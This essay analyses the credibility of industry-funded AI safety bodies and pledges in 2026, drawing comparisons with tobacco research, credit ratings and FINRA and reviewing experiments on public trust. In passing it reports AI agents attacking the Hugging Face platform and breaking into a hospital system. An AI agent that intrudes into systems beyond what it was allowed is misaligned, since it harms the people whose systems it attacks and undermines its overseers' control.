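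Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. An audit programme costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $100 million. Founding companies that wanted to exploit this would write rules that matched their existing practice, keep smaller companies out of the drafting, and resist exemptions for developers whose models pose little risk.

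The accord again gives the critics some support, because its last lines raise the possibility of turning the four layers of control into law. AI Central argued that if Congress did that, the signatories would have written the rules and shown that they complied before the rules took effect. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, made a similar complaint two weeks before the signing. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported him saying that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were seeking "barriers to entry". Antitrust experts said existing law allows companies to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe, which makes the request for an exemption look either unnecessary or too broad. But Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to discuss safety,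 so the planners of SAFA were not united behind Amodei's request.

The accusation fits the plans for a standards body less well, because both Google and Hassabis proposed to cover only models above a threshold, which would exempt most small developers. But AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* observed that a company that helps set the threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. This is a fair objection to SAFA, whose founders would help set its threshold.

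Gomez also drew a parallel with credit rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable credit ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three agencies official status. It published no criteria for how other firms could qualify. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

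This is a useful warning about one of SAFA's intended jobs, accrediting auditors. If SAFA approved only a few firms, and the laboratories chose and paid them, the firms would have little competition and good reason to please their clients. But a government created the barrier that protected the rating agencies, and SAFA has no government behind it. Judging by Gomez's example, SAFA would be more dangerous to competition if it gained the official backing its planners first wanted, though that backing would also help it enforce its rules.

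### Announcements timed to a scandal or a bill

A company that wants to calm the public will announce a safety body when people are alarmed or legislators are about to vote. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections and a week after a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). On the same day, a legal non-profit sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A day later, news broke that the FTC was investigating AI companies for possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

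These dates suggest a public relations motive, but companies that sincerely wanted to prevent accidents would also act after one, because accidents show people what can go wrong. The chemical companies that Barnett and King studied launched Responsible Care after Bhopal for a mixture of both reasons. Better evidence would come from the order of events before the announcement and from what the founders did once public attention had moved on.

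SAFA does fairly well on the first of these. Google proposed such a body in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI confirmed the talks days after Coxon's resignation had caused an uproar, which looked convenient. The uproar may have affected when the public heard about the plan, but it did not produce it. What the founders will do when attention fades is still unknown. If the announcement was their main aim, they will put off appointing a chief executive, the budget will stay small, and SAFA's first standards will arrive late or not at all.

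### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

The case that critics of corporate science cite most often began in December 1953. Researchers led by Ernst Wynder had just reported that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice produced tumours, and earlier studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the large American cigarette companies, except Liggett & Myers, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the historian Allan Brandt's *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), the firm's founder, John Hill, advised them against simply denying the findings and proposed that they fund research through a new body with the word "research" in its name.

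On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which ran in more than 400 newspapers. The signatories said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would direct the work, with a board of scientists who had no stake in the cigarette industry.

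They kept the promise about the scientists. The director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan. He had founded the Jackson Laboratory, a leading centre for mouse research, and had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. The advisory board included the Harvard statistician Edwin B. Wilson, the Cornell pharmacologist McKeen Cattell and Leon Jacobson, a physician at the University of Chicago. But Hill & Knowlton supplied the committee's executive secretary, W. T. Hoyt, who had no scientific training and had once sold advertising.

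The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, also gave more than $200 million over the years to scientists at universities and hospitals. Much of the work was respectable, and some was good. But Little believed that heredity largely determined who got cancer, and he told a television audience in 1955 that nobody had identified a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Many of the grants went to research on the basic biology of disease, and few went to direct tests of whether cigarettes caused it. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the council was funding in 1989, the great majority said they believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal disease. The council could fund them without risk because their grants seldom required them to study those questions.

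Internal documents began to leak in 1994, and lawsuits brought out millions more pages. In February 1953, nearly a year before the *Frank Statement*, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A Hill & Knowlton memorandum from that December read, "There is only one problem — confidence, and how to establish it." British tobacco scientists who visited the United States in 1958 found that all but one of the people they met, including members of the advisory board, thought smoking caused lung cancer. In 1974 Alexander Spears of the Lorillard company wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research projects for purposes such as public relations and its position in lawsuits, rather than to meet scientific goals. From the mid-1960s, lawyers picked some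 "special projects" without review by the advisory board.

American cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then recovered and rose until 1963. No one can say how much the committee contributed to the recovery, because the companies were also advertising filter cigarettes heavily. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public and that the committee and its successor had been part of the scheme.

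Honest experts and large grants are weak evidence that an industry-backed body is credible, since the tobacco committee had both. It did not pay for the studies that could do its founders the most harm, and outsiders seldom asked whether it did. For an AI body, the equivalent would be research on when a laboratory should withhold a model that is ready to sell.

### Companies that announce the danger

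An obvious objection to the comparison is that tobacco companies told customers their product was safe, whereas AI companies warn that theirs could be catastrophic, which an industry trying to cast doubt on a danger would be unlikely to do. Amodei, for example, said that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months.

Critics reply that a warning can also benefit the companies that would manage the danger. In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published a letter about a "limited window" to defend against cyberattacks carried out by AI. They asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI, which some signatories sell. J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the plan would enrich the companies without protecting the public, according to Common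 Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. He argued that if the threat justified urgent action, it also justified binding rules for the companies that had created it. A frightening account of a product may also persuade investors that it is powerful and officials that only its makers understand it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology.

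By late October, Clegg was calling tech leaders' warnings about AI "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). He still wants outside rules, because he thinks the companies need supervision for more ordinary reasons.

The critics' reply plausibly explains the August letter, but it explains less of what happened in the following weeks. If warnings were mainly a sales technique, companies would warn about dangers they could charge to fix and avoid steps that cost them money. OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Amodei asked for compulsory audits of every American frontier company, including his own. Coxon and Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave some of the starkest warnings after leaving their jobs, so neither stood to manage the danger for an employer. Opponents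 can also use the warnings against the companies. In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five AI companies to stop the development of systems that the groups say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026).

A later episode in tobacco's history is a closer comparison. Around 2000, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, publicly accepted the medical consensus that smoking causes disease and began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. Smaller competitors called the resulting bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the company that already led the market. Many public health groups supported the bill anyway, and Congress passed it in 2009. Philip Morris probably stood to gain from the law, but it also gave the government powers over cigarettes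 that it had lacked for half a century.

AI companies can also be open about dangers in general and much less so about their own accidents. A warning about the whole technology does a company less harm than admitting that its agent broke into a particular hospital system, and it gives no victim a claim for damages. The Australian government's complaint that the disclosure of the OpenAI incident was inadequate is the kind of evidence that would support the tobacco comparison. AI Central reported that the FTC's investigation covers how companies disclosed and contained such incidents, and that the agency plans to demand documents and compel executives to testify. The investigation could reveal within a year or two whether what the companies knew matched what they told the public, which took forty years in the case of tobacco.

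## The view that credibility depends on how the body is built

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee had a respected director and plenty of money, but no rule required it to fund the studies its founders feared. People who hold the third view see that as a flaw in the committee's design. They look first at who controls a body's money, appointments and evidence. They give less weight to founders' motives, which are hard to know and can change with the next chief executive.

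Nguyen and colleagues gave a detailed version of this view on 23 July 2026, nine days after Hassabis published his essay. They thought a body inspired by FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real problem, but that the remaining design choices were harder than choosing FINRA as the model. They expected those choices to decide whether regulators and the public trusted the body for decades or had to rebuild it after its first crisis.

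### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen and colleagues grouped those choices under independence, access and talent, measurement, national security, and legitimacy. Independence covers the familiar worry that companies would be paying for their own supervision. Access limits what independence can achieve, because even a board with no ties to industry can judge only the models that companies let it examine.

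Measurement is difficult because there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that models reach the top score and their results no longer distinguish them. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and the uncertainty can be large. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, for example, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. Developers also change their models after testing, so a certificate can soon be out of date. Even a reliable finding has limited effect while the industry has no agreed standard for how developers should respond.

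The comparison with FINRA is weakest on national security. Examining stockbrokers does not produce military secrets, but testing an AI model might, for example by showing that it can break into a power grid. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues feared that the body could either become an extension of the intelligence services without their legal and physical protections, or avoid sensitive subjects altogether, in which case the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

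As for legitimacy, they expected officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They also doubted the public would trust testers who studied only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

### FINRA and the credit rating agencies

Stockbroking firms fund FINRA through fees, and American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry governors on its board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and the board appoints the public ones. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Under these rules, funding FINRA does not give its members control over it, though how well it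 has used its powers to punish misconduct is a separate question.

Even so, Nguyen and colleagues report a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. A narrow majority offers little protection against this. On a hypothetical board of eleven public and ten industry governors, one public governor who hopes for a job in the industry could swing a vote. Hassabis's independent majority would have the same weakness unless its rules also covered what members did before and after they served.

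Nguyen and colleagues say the closest precedent for laboratories that pay their own evaluators is the credit rating business, an example Gomez also used. Bond issuers chose and paid the agency that rated their bonds. An agency that gave a low rating risked losing the next contract to a competitor, so it had a reason to be generous even without a bribe.

FINRA and the rating agencies are both funded by the companies they judge. But bond issuers could take their business to a more lenient agency, an option stockbrokers don't have with FINRA. Letting companies choose who judges them may therefore do more harm than having them pay for it.

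Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a laboratory and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report brings a 30% chance of losing the contract, writing one costs the auditor $7.5 million on average. If a central office assigns auditors and pays them from a levy on all laboratories, that cost disappears, although the money still comes from the same companies. The central office would then need its own protection from the laboratories, so appointments to it matter as much as its funding.

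### Keeping industry money away from the definitions

Nguyen and colleagues' first recommendation is to separate three functions from the start, both organisationally and financially. One is writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Another is building the testing infrastructure, the shared software and equipment that evaluators use. The third is evaluation, in which testers apply the specifications to a particular model.

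They would bar AI companies from funding the specifications. Industry could instead pay for the infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body whose tools every evaluator could use. The companies' money would then support the expensive parts of testing, but not the decisions that most need impartiality.

The specifications need the strictest protection because a small change to them affects every later test. For example, the people writing a specification might have to decide whether a model fails if it gives dangerous biological help in 1% of attempts or only in 10%. A company that persuaded them to choose 10% would not need to pressure any evaluator, since honest evaluators would pass its model.

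Neutral funders are harder to find than the proposal implies. A charitable foundation may hold shares in AI companies, and a government may want its country's leading AI company to succeed.

Public money removes one conflict of interest but can introduce another. Canada's government, for example, announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere ahead of its autumn 2026 budget, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Canada and Cohere then both signed the Paris call, under which national authorities are supposed to oversee developers.

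Companies could also influence the results through the infrastructure they pay for. If they build excellent tools for testing hacking skills but poor ones for detecting deception, evaluators will learn more about hacking than about deception. Letting outsiders decide which tools to build would reduce this risk, and so would making the code open so that other researchers can find the gaps.

### Six features to look for

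Most of these concerns come down to features that an outsider can look up in a charter or a contract:

- **Who pays:** whether the money comes from the companies under review, and whether they can withdraw it or move it to a more lenient judge.
- **Who appoints and dismisses:** whether the companies choose the leaders, and whether they can remove a director or auditor who displeases them.
- **Access to models:** whether inspectors have a right to examine a model, including one the company has not released, or need permission each time.
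- **Publication:** whether the public sees the findings, and who decides what stays secret.
- **Penalties:** what a company loses if it breaks the rules or ignores a finding.
- **Freedom to dissent:** whether members and staff can object in public and keep their positions.

In practice, access comes first, because inspectors can't report or penalize problems they haven't seen. Publishing their findings can partly make up for weak penalties, since customers, insurers and courts can act on them. Freedom to dissent publicly is a safeguard for when the formal rules fail. For example, outsiders know how the European guidelines lost their "red lines" because Metzinger was free to write about it.

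### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). It is two pages long, including the signatures (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

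The accord's four layers of control apply to any company that trains and deploys frontier models. The internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. The internal team and the outside auditor both report to the board committee, which must be independent and make sure the company fixes any problems.

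Long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) show how much the layers leave to each company. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a laboratory with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned.

The accord also resembles the arrangement that went wrong in credit rating. It sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick its own auditor and agree the terms with it. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or give the auditor access to everything the auditor requests.

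The accord has no legal penalties either. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. One sentence is firmer than the wording Connor Martin criticised, because in it the signatories state that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That makes it harder for a company to claim later that it only endorsed an idea, but the sentence does not define what counts as a robust control.

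The deadlines the signatories accepted on 3 December fill part of that gap, but the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards. Auditors may therefore start work before they have common standards to check against. If the standards are specific, later audits could allow comparisons between companies, which the September text did not.

### The Paris call

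The Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November, covers more of the six features. Reports differ on how many companies joined. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. According to *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named the same ten, along with six governments and four civil society groups.

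The Dutch government's copy of the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), leaves out Sakana AI and lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those nine are France and the eight other countries whose heads of state or government took part in the meeting, according to the Élysée statement relayed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Dutch officials may have counted some participants as signatories. The same statement mentions executives from seven companies at the meeting, which probably explains why Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven companies. Ten is the best-supported number of companies, and Google and Meta are on none of the lists.

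Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The qualification matters for signatories that publish models for anyone to download, because they cannot switch off other people's copies.

The call makes clearly stronger commitments on publication than the accord does. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which would let readers compare companies' results. Limiting publication to non-sensitive findings also partly addresses the national security problem, although the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

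The commitment on access is weaker. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. Since companies already grant access at their own discretion, a company could keep this promise without giving testers any more access than it does now.

The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Companies must already obey compulsory standards, so the promise adds something only where a government endorses a voluntary one. If a government recognised SAFA's standards, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have promised to follow them, but Google, the third company behind SAFA, would not have.

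Governments agreed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, which gives staff more room to dissent than the accord does. They also recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, but liability could become a penalty only after legislatures act. The Élysée's statement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. Stanciuc adds that the signatories did not agree on a level of danger at which a developer would have to stop, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call lacked means of enforcement.

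Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's contents, but he criticized it for providing no regulators to follow up. He said such pledges had failed before for that reason.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential discussions that led to the Dumfries House Principles, which it launched on 4 December. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, caution in developing frontier AI, human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and they also cover opportunities in work and education.

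The principles are a framework for making choices and do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Most of the six features do not apply because there is no organisation with a board, budget or inspectors for an outsider to examine. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers had to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they change, and being ready to intervene.

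The principles address one of Nguyen and colleagues' concerns about legitimacy by covering work and fairness, which the accord's four layers leave out. They cover the broadest range of public concerns of any of the pledges but have the least institutional structure to support them.

### SAFA as planned

SAFA could have much more formal structure, but its founders had settled few of the terms that matter for credibility. The table compares the September 2026 plan with the two more detailed pledges.

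| Feature | White House accord | Paris call | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each company hires its own auditor | No budget in the text | Undecided |
| Who appoints and dismisses | Each company chooses its auditor and board committee | No governing body; national authorities oversee standards | Working group was considering leaders; rules for dismissal undecided |
| Access to models | No guaranteed right | Where appropriate, under existing arrangements | Support for outside tests; right of access undecided |
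| Publication | Not required | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format | Undecided |
| Penalties | None in law | None set | Undecided |
| Freedom to dissent | Not covered | Governments to offer whistleblower channels | Undecided |

The plan already conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' main recommendation in one respect. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and might also run tests. If its founders fund it, laboratories' money will support both the benchmarks and any testing.

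One modest change that could reduce the conflict is to have a public agency or an independently funded institute write the specifications, while SAFA pays for shared tools and assigns accredited auditors to laboratories. The obvious American candidate to write them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some of SAFA's planners doubted that it had enough resources for testing. Without more public money, the two roles might not be separate in practice.

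### Would companies accept a strict design?

Supporters of industry backing can reply that a body with perfect rules and no members achieves nothing. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence for this. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk objected to the proposed self-regulatory organisation, and the draft order stalled. All three signed the much looser accord in September. Google and Meta joined the accord but not the Paris call, though their reasons may have been unrelated to the call's terms.

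But the three men reportedly worried about who would be chosen to run the body, and about power passing to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fair rules on appointments might have eased that worry. A strict design can attract companies that fear their rivals will otherwise control the rules, even though it deters companies that dislike inspection.

The cost to honest members also depends on how accurate the inspections are. In the earlier example of five companies, the agreement to spend jointly on safety saved each company 3 a year, and a company that secretly stopped spending gained 5. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in half of all years but wrongly penalise an honest company in one year in ten. The penalty must then exceed 12.5 to deter cheating. At that level, false accusations cost an honest company about 1.25 a year, which is less than the agreement saves it. If inspectors catch a cheat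 in only one year in five, with the same rate of false accusations, the penalty must exceed 50. False accusations then cost an honest company at least 5 a year, so it would rather have no agreement.

Companies that resist giving inspectors access may therefore be making the scheme worse for themselves, because a scheme with poor inspection has to rely on harsh penalties. This argument is strongest for companies that intend to comply, since a company that plans to cut corners would prefer inspectors who see little.

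Critics who regard these bodies as public relations predict that companies will refuse any design that binds them, so any design they accept must be weak. The Paris call defers to existing arrangements and neither autumn pledge has penalties, which is consistent with this prediction. On this view, a list of good features is useful mainly as a draft for legislation.

The prediction is more convincing for penalties than for access. Amodei and Altman have both promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and their companies came close to a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Such a contract can bind a company without a new law, if someone outside the two companies can enforce it. Amodei and Hassabis have also asked for a body that could eventually block a release. That request commits them to little while Congress has passed nothing, but SAFA's founders could write some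 of the same obligations into its membership contract, including a fine for refusing an inspection and a promise not to dismiss an auditor for a critical report.

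## How corporate sponsorship changes public trust

A fine for refusing an inspection might make SAFA more effective, but hardly anyone outside the industry will read its membership contract. Most people will know only which companies founded it and who pays for it. Social scientists have tested how much such knowledge affects trust, mainly with food companies and environmental advisers. In several of their experiments, a company's involvement reduced trust considerably, and respected partners and formal safeguards restored only part of it. Who sat on a board mattered less once people knew what the board had recommended.

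### A food company among scientists

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 526 American adults about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are unhealthy. Everyone read the same description of the study, except that each person was assigned one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (a government health agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a campaign group).

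Participants then rated the partnership's procedural fairness, roughly how much they expected it to work without bias and listen to all sides, whatever it concluded. For example, they rated from 1 to 7 whether the partners would use the best evidence and whether they would hide findings that did not suit them. In a second experiment, 627 people answered the same questions about a study of new genetically modified grains that might be healthier than existing ones, with the Food and Drug Administration replacing the health agency.

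The table gives the average fairness ratings.

| Other partners | Trans fats, without Kellogg's | Trans fats, with Kellogg's | Grains, without Kellogg's | Grains, with Kellogg's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.64 | – | 3.95 |
| University | 5.17 | 4.23 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Government agency | 4.91 | 4.17 | 4.97 | 4.14 |
| Campaign group | 5.42 | 4.18 | 5.12 | 4.01 |
| University and agency | 4.86 | 4.23 | 4.86 | 3.95 |
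| University and campaign group | 5.48 | 4.82 | 5.32 | 4.58 |
| Agency and campaign group | 5.44 | 4.26 | 4.77 | 4.43 |
| All three | 5.29 | 4.56 | 5.03 | 4.80 |

Adding Kellogg's lowered the rating in all fourteen comparisons. Each figure comes from only 26 to 50 people, so the estimates that pool all the groups are more reliable. By those estimates, Kellogg's lowered a partnership's rating by 0.92 points in the trans fats experiment and 0.73 in the grains experiment. The campaign group raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. The university seemed to raise it by about 0.2 both times, which was too little to distinguish from chance in either experiment, and the government agency made no difference to perceived fairness.

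Respected partners therefore offset some of the loss. If their estimated effects are added together, the three partners would offset about 0.60 of the 0.92 points lost in the trans fats experiment and 0.42 of the 0.73 lost in the grains experiment. The loss might have been larger with a less popular company than Kellogg's, which the researchers chose partly because students in an earlier test had liked it better than similar food companies.

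Lower perceived fairness also seemed to make people less willing to act on the findings. Participants rated how far they would base their diet on the research, share it with people they knew, and want the government to pay attention to it. Kellogg's involvement lowered these ratings by 0.61 and 0.44 points through its effect on perceived fairness, and had almost no separate effect. This fits the idea that people discount research when they expect the process to be biased. But participants rated fairness and their willingness to act in the same questionnaire, so the experiments cannot prove that one affected the other.

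To find out why the company's involvement did so much harm, the researchers asked another 222 people to describe the trans fats partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. When the partnership included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% when it did not. One person wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption". About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep the company in check, though some only hoped so. They trusted the university most to do this, even though the campaign group had raised the fairness ratings more.

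The Partnership on AI resembles the mixed partnerships in these experiments because its members include charities and academics as well as companies. The Frontier Model Forum is closer to Kellogg's working alone, which was rated lowest in the trans fats experiment and tied for lowest in the other. The comparison is loose, since participants judged one study by one company. But AI companies testing AI have the same obvious stake in the results as a food company studying an ingredient it uses.

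### How much safeguards help

Besley's group went on to test whether safeguards would reassure people. In *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* (2019), participants again read about a planned study of trans fats. The description mentioned that critics had blamed conflicts of interest for errors in earlier research. Some participants then read that the partnership would adopt one of three safeguards:

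- an arm's-length contract, which gave the university scientists sole control over the study's design, interpretation and publication
- an independent advisory board, with members from government, industry, campaign groups and other universities, to give guidance on the same matters
- open data, a promise to publish all the data and analyses at the end

The first experiment had 1,263 participants. Partnerships that included Kellogg's scored between 0.96 and 1.27 points lower than a university and a campaign group working without it. The arm's-length contract raised ratings by 0.42 points, the advisory board by 0.28, and open data by 0.17, though the open data result could have been chance.

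Another 1,076 people took part in an experiment that combined the safeguards. Without any safeguards, a university working with Kellogg's scored 4.45, and one working with the campaign group scored 5.81. One safeguard raised the score of the Kellogg's partnership by about 0.41 points on average, and adding a second or third produced no measurable further gain. Its best combination, an arm's-length contract with open data, scored 5.20. Every version of the partnership without Kellogg's scored at least 5.51.

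The experiments do not show which safeguard works best, because open data did worst of the three in one experiment and best in the other. The advisory board might have impressed people more if it had excluded industry members and had been able to do more than give guidance.

Participants rated a partnership with three safeguards about as highly as one with a single safeguard, which complicates the view that credibility depends on a body's structure. Structure may still determine how much trust a body deserves, but a company that cared only about its image would have a reason to adopt one cheap safeguard, announce it and stop. If SAFA's founders want stricter features, such as a right to inspect unreleased models, they will probably need reasons other than popularity.

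Participants learned about each safeguard only from a few sentences describing a fictional project. Officials and business customers can read a real contract and watch whether a company follows it, so strict terms may impress them more. The researchers also thought that longer descriptions of the safeguards might have had more effect.

### Board membership and political outlook

In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its Science Advisory Board. The change lowered the share of members from academia and raised the share from industry. Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, tested how the public would see such a board. One of the researchers, Joseph Árvai, had served on the EPA's board (University of Michigan's Ford School, *Government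 science boards are seen through a political lens*, 2020).

The 900 participants were a nationally representative sample of American adults. Each considered a board on which 80%, 50% or 20% of the scientists came from industry and the rest from universities. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the board with an academic majority 0.83 points less likely to support business interests than the one with an industry majority. They trusted it 0.44 points more to make unbiased recommendations. An even split produced more than 60% of each improvement.

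Much of the gain in public trust therefore came from ending the industry majority, even without giving outsiders control. But on an evenly split board, industry members who vote together can still block a decision. As with the safeguards, a modest reform improved the board's image a good deal but left the companies with considerable power.

The size of the effect varied with political outlook. The estimates imply that a person two points more liberal than average, on a seven-point scale, trusted the academic-majority board about 0.9 points more than the industry-majority board to be unbiased, while a person two points more conservative trusted the two boards about equally. These estimates adjust for people's values, income, education and other characteristics. Without the adjustments, the political difference was generally smaller but still detectable.

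Conservatives were more likely than liberals to expect a board to support business interests, whoever its members were, but they did not seem to object to this. A safety body with many company representatives may therefore lose more trust on the left than on the right. Laws often need votes from both parties, so a body that only one side trusts is less likely to settle an argument about regulation.

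### Strict advice and self-interest

The same researchers got a different result when participants knew what a board had recommended. *Industry‐Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (Árvai, Gray and colleagues, 2020) again varied the share of industry scientists, but each board also made a recommendation in a scenario based on real EPA deliberations. Participants were more satisfied with a board, and considered it more legitimate, when it recommended stricter management of a risk. They still thought industry-dominated boards were more strongly motivated to protect business, but the share of industry scientists had no detectable effect on satisfaction or legitimacy.

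The two experiments probably produced different results because participants in the earlier one had only the membership to judge by. Besley and colleagues describe perceived fairness as a shortcut people use when they are unsure what the correct outcome is. When people expect an environmental agency to protect them, a strict decision gives them something else to judge by. Until SAFA issues standards or findings, most people can judge it only by its founders.

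Strict advice from an industry board could also be persuasive because it goes against the members' own interests. Petty, Fleming and colleagues explain that when a claim benefits its source, listeners cannot tell whether the source believes it or simply stands to gain. When a source argues against its own interests, self-interest no longer explains the statement, so listeners trust the source more and think the message is more likely to be true.

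A hypothetical example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An industry-run board approves every safe model, but it also approves half of the dangerous ones. If the board approves this model, the listener should raise their estimate of the probability that it is safe from 50% to only 67%. If the board rejects it, the listener can be certain it is dangerous, because the board never rejects a safe model.

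The results of Árvai and colleagues do not show that people reasoned this way. If participants had, strictness should have helped industry-dominated boards more than academic ones, and the board's membership would have mattered. Participants may simply have wanted stricter protection, whoever recommended it.

Americans seem to want strictness in AI too. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development. SAFA could therefore probably win public trust by recommending that a company delay a model.

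The trust such a recommendation deserved would depend on whose model it concerned. If SAFA told OpenAI to delay a finished product, it would be acting against a founder's commercial interest. If it set a strict standard that only an outside competitor failed, its founders could benefit. Both decisions would look strict in a headline, so people who judge a body mainly by its strictness might give SAFA equal credit for them.

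### Hidden sponsorship

Participants in all these experiments knew that industry was involved. A company that expects its name to lower trust by a point has a reason to leave its name out. It can do this through a front group, an organisation whose public-spirited name conceals its corporate sponsor.

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, published by Michael Pfau and colleagues in 2007, describes an experiment in which front groups' campaigns influenced people's opinions as long as the sponsor stayed hidden. When participants learned who was behind a campaign, the effect turned against the sponsor. Warning people about front groups in advance could also reduce the groups' influence.

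Studies of medical research also help explain why sponsors might prefer to stay hidden. Besley and colleagues cite experiments in which readers thought less of research, and trusted the researchers less, when they learned that industry had paid for it. Trust fell further when the financial interest was larger.

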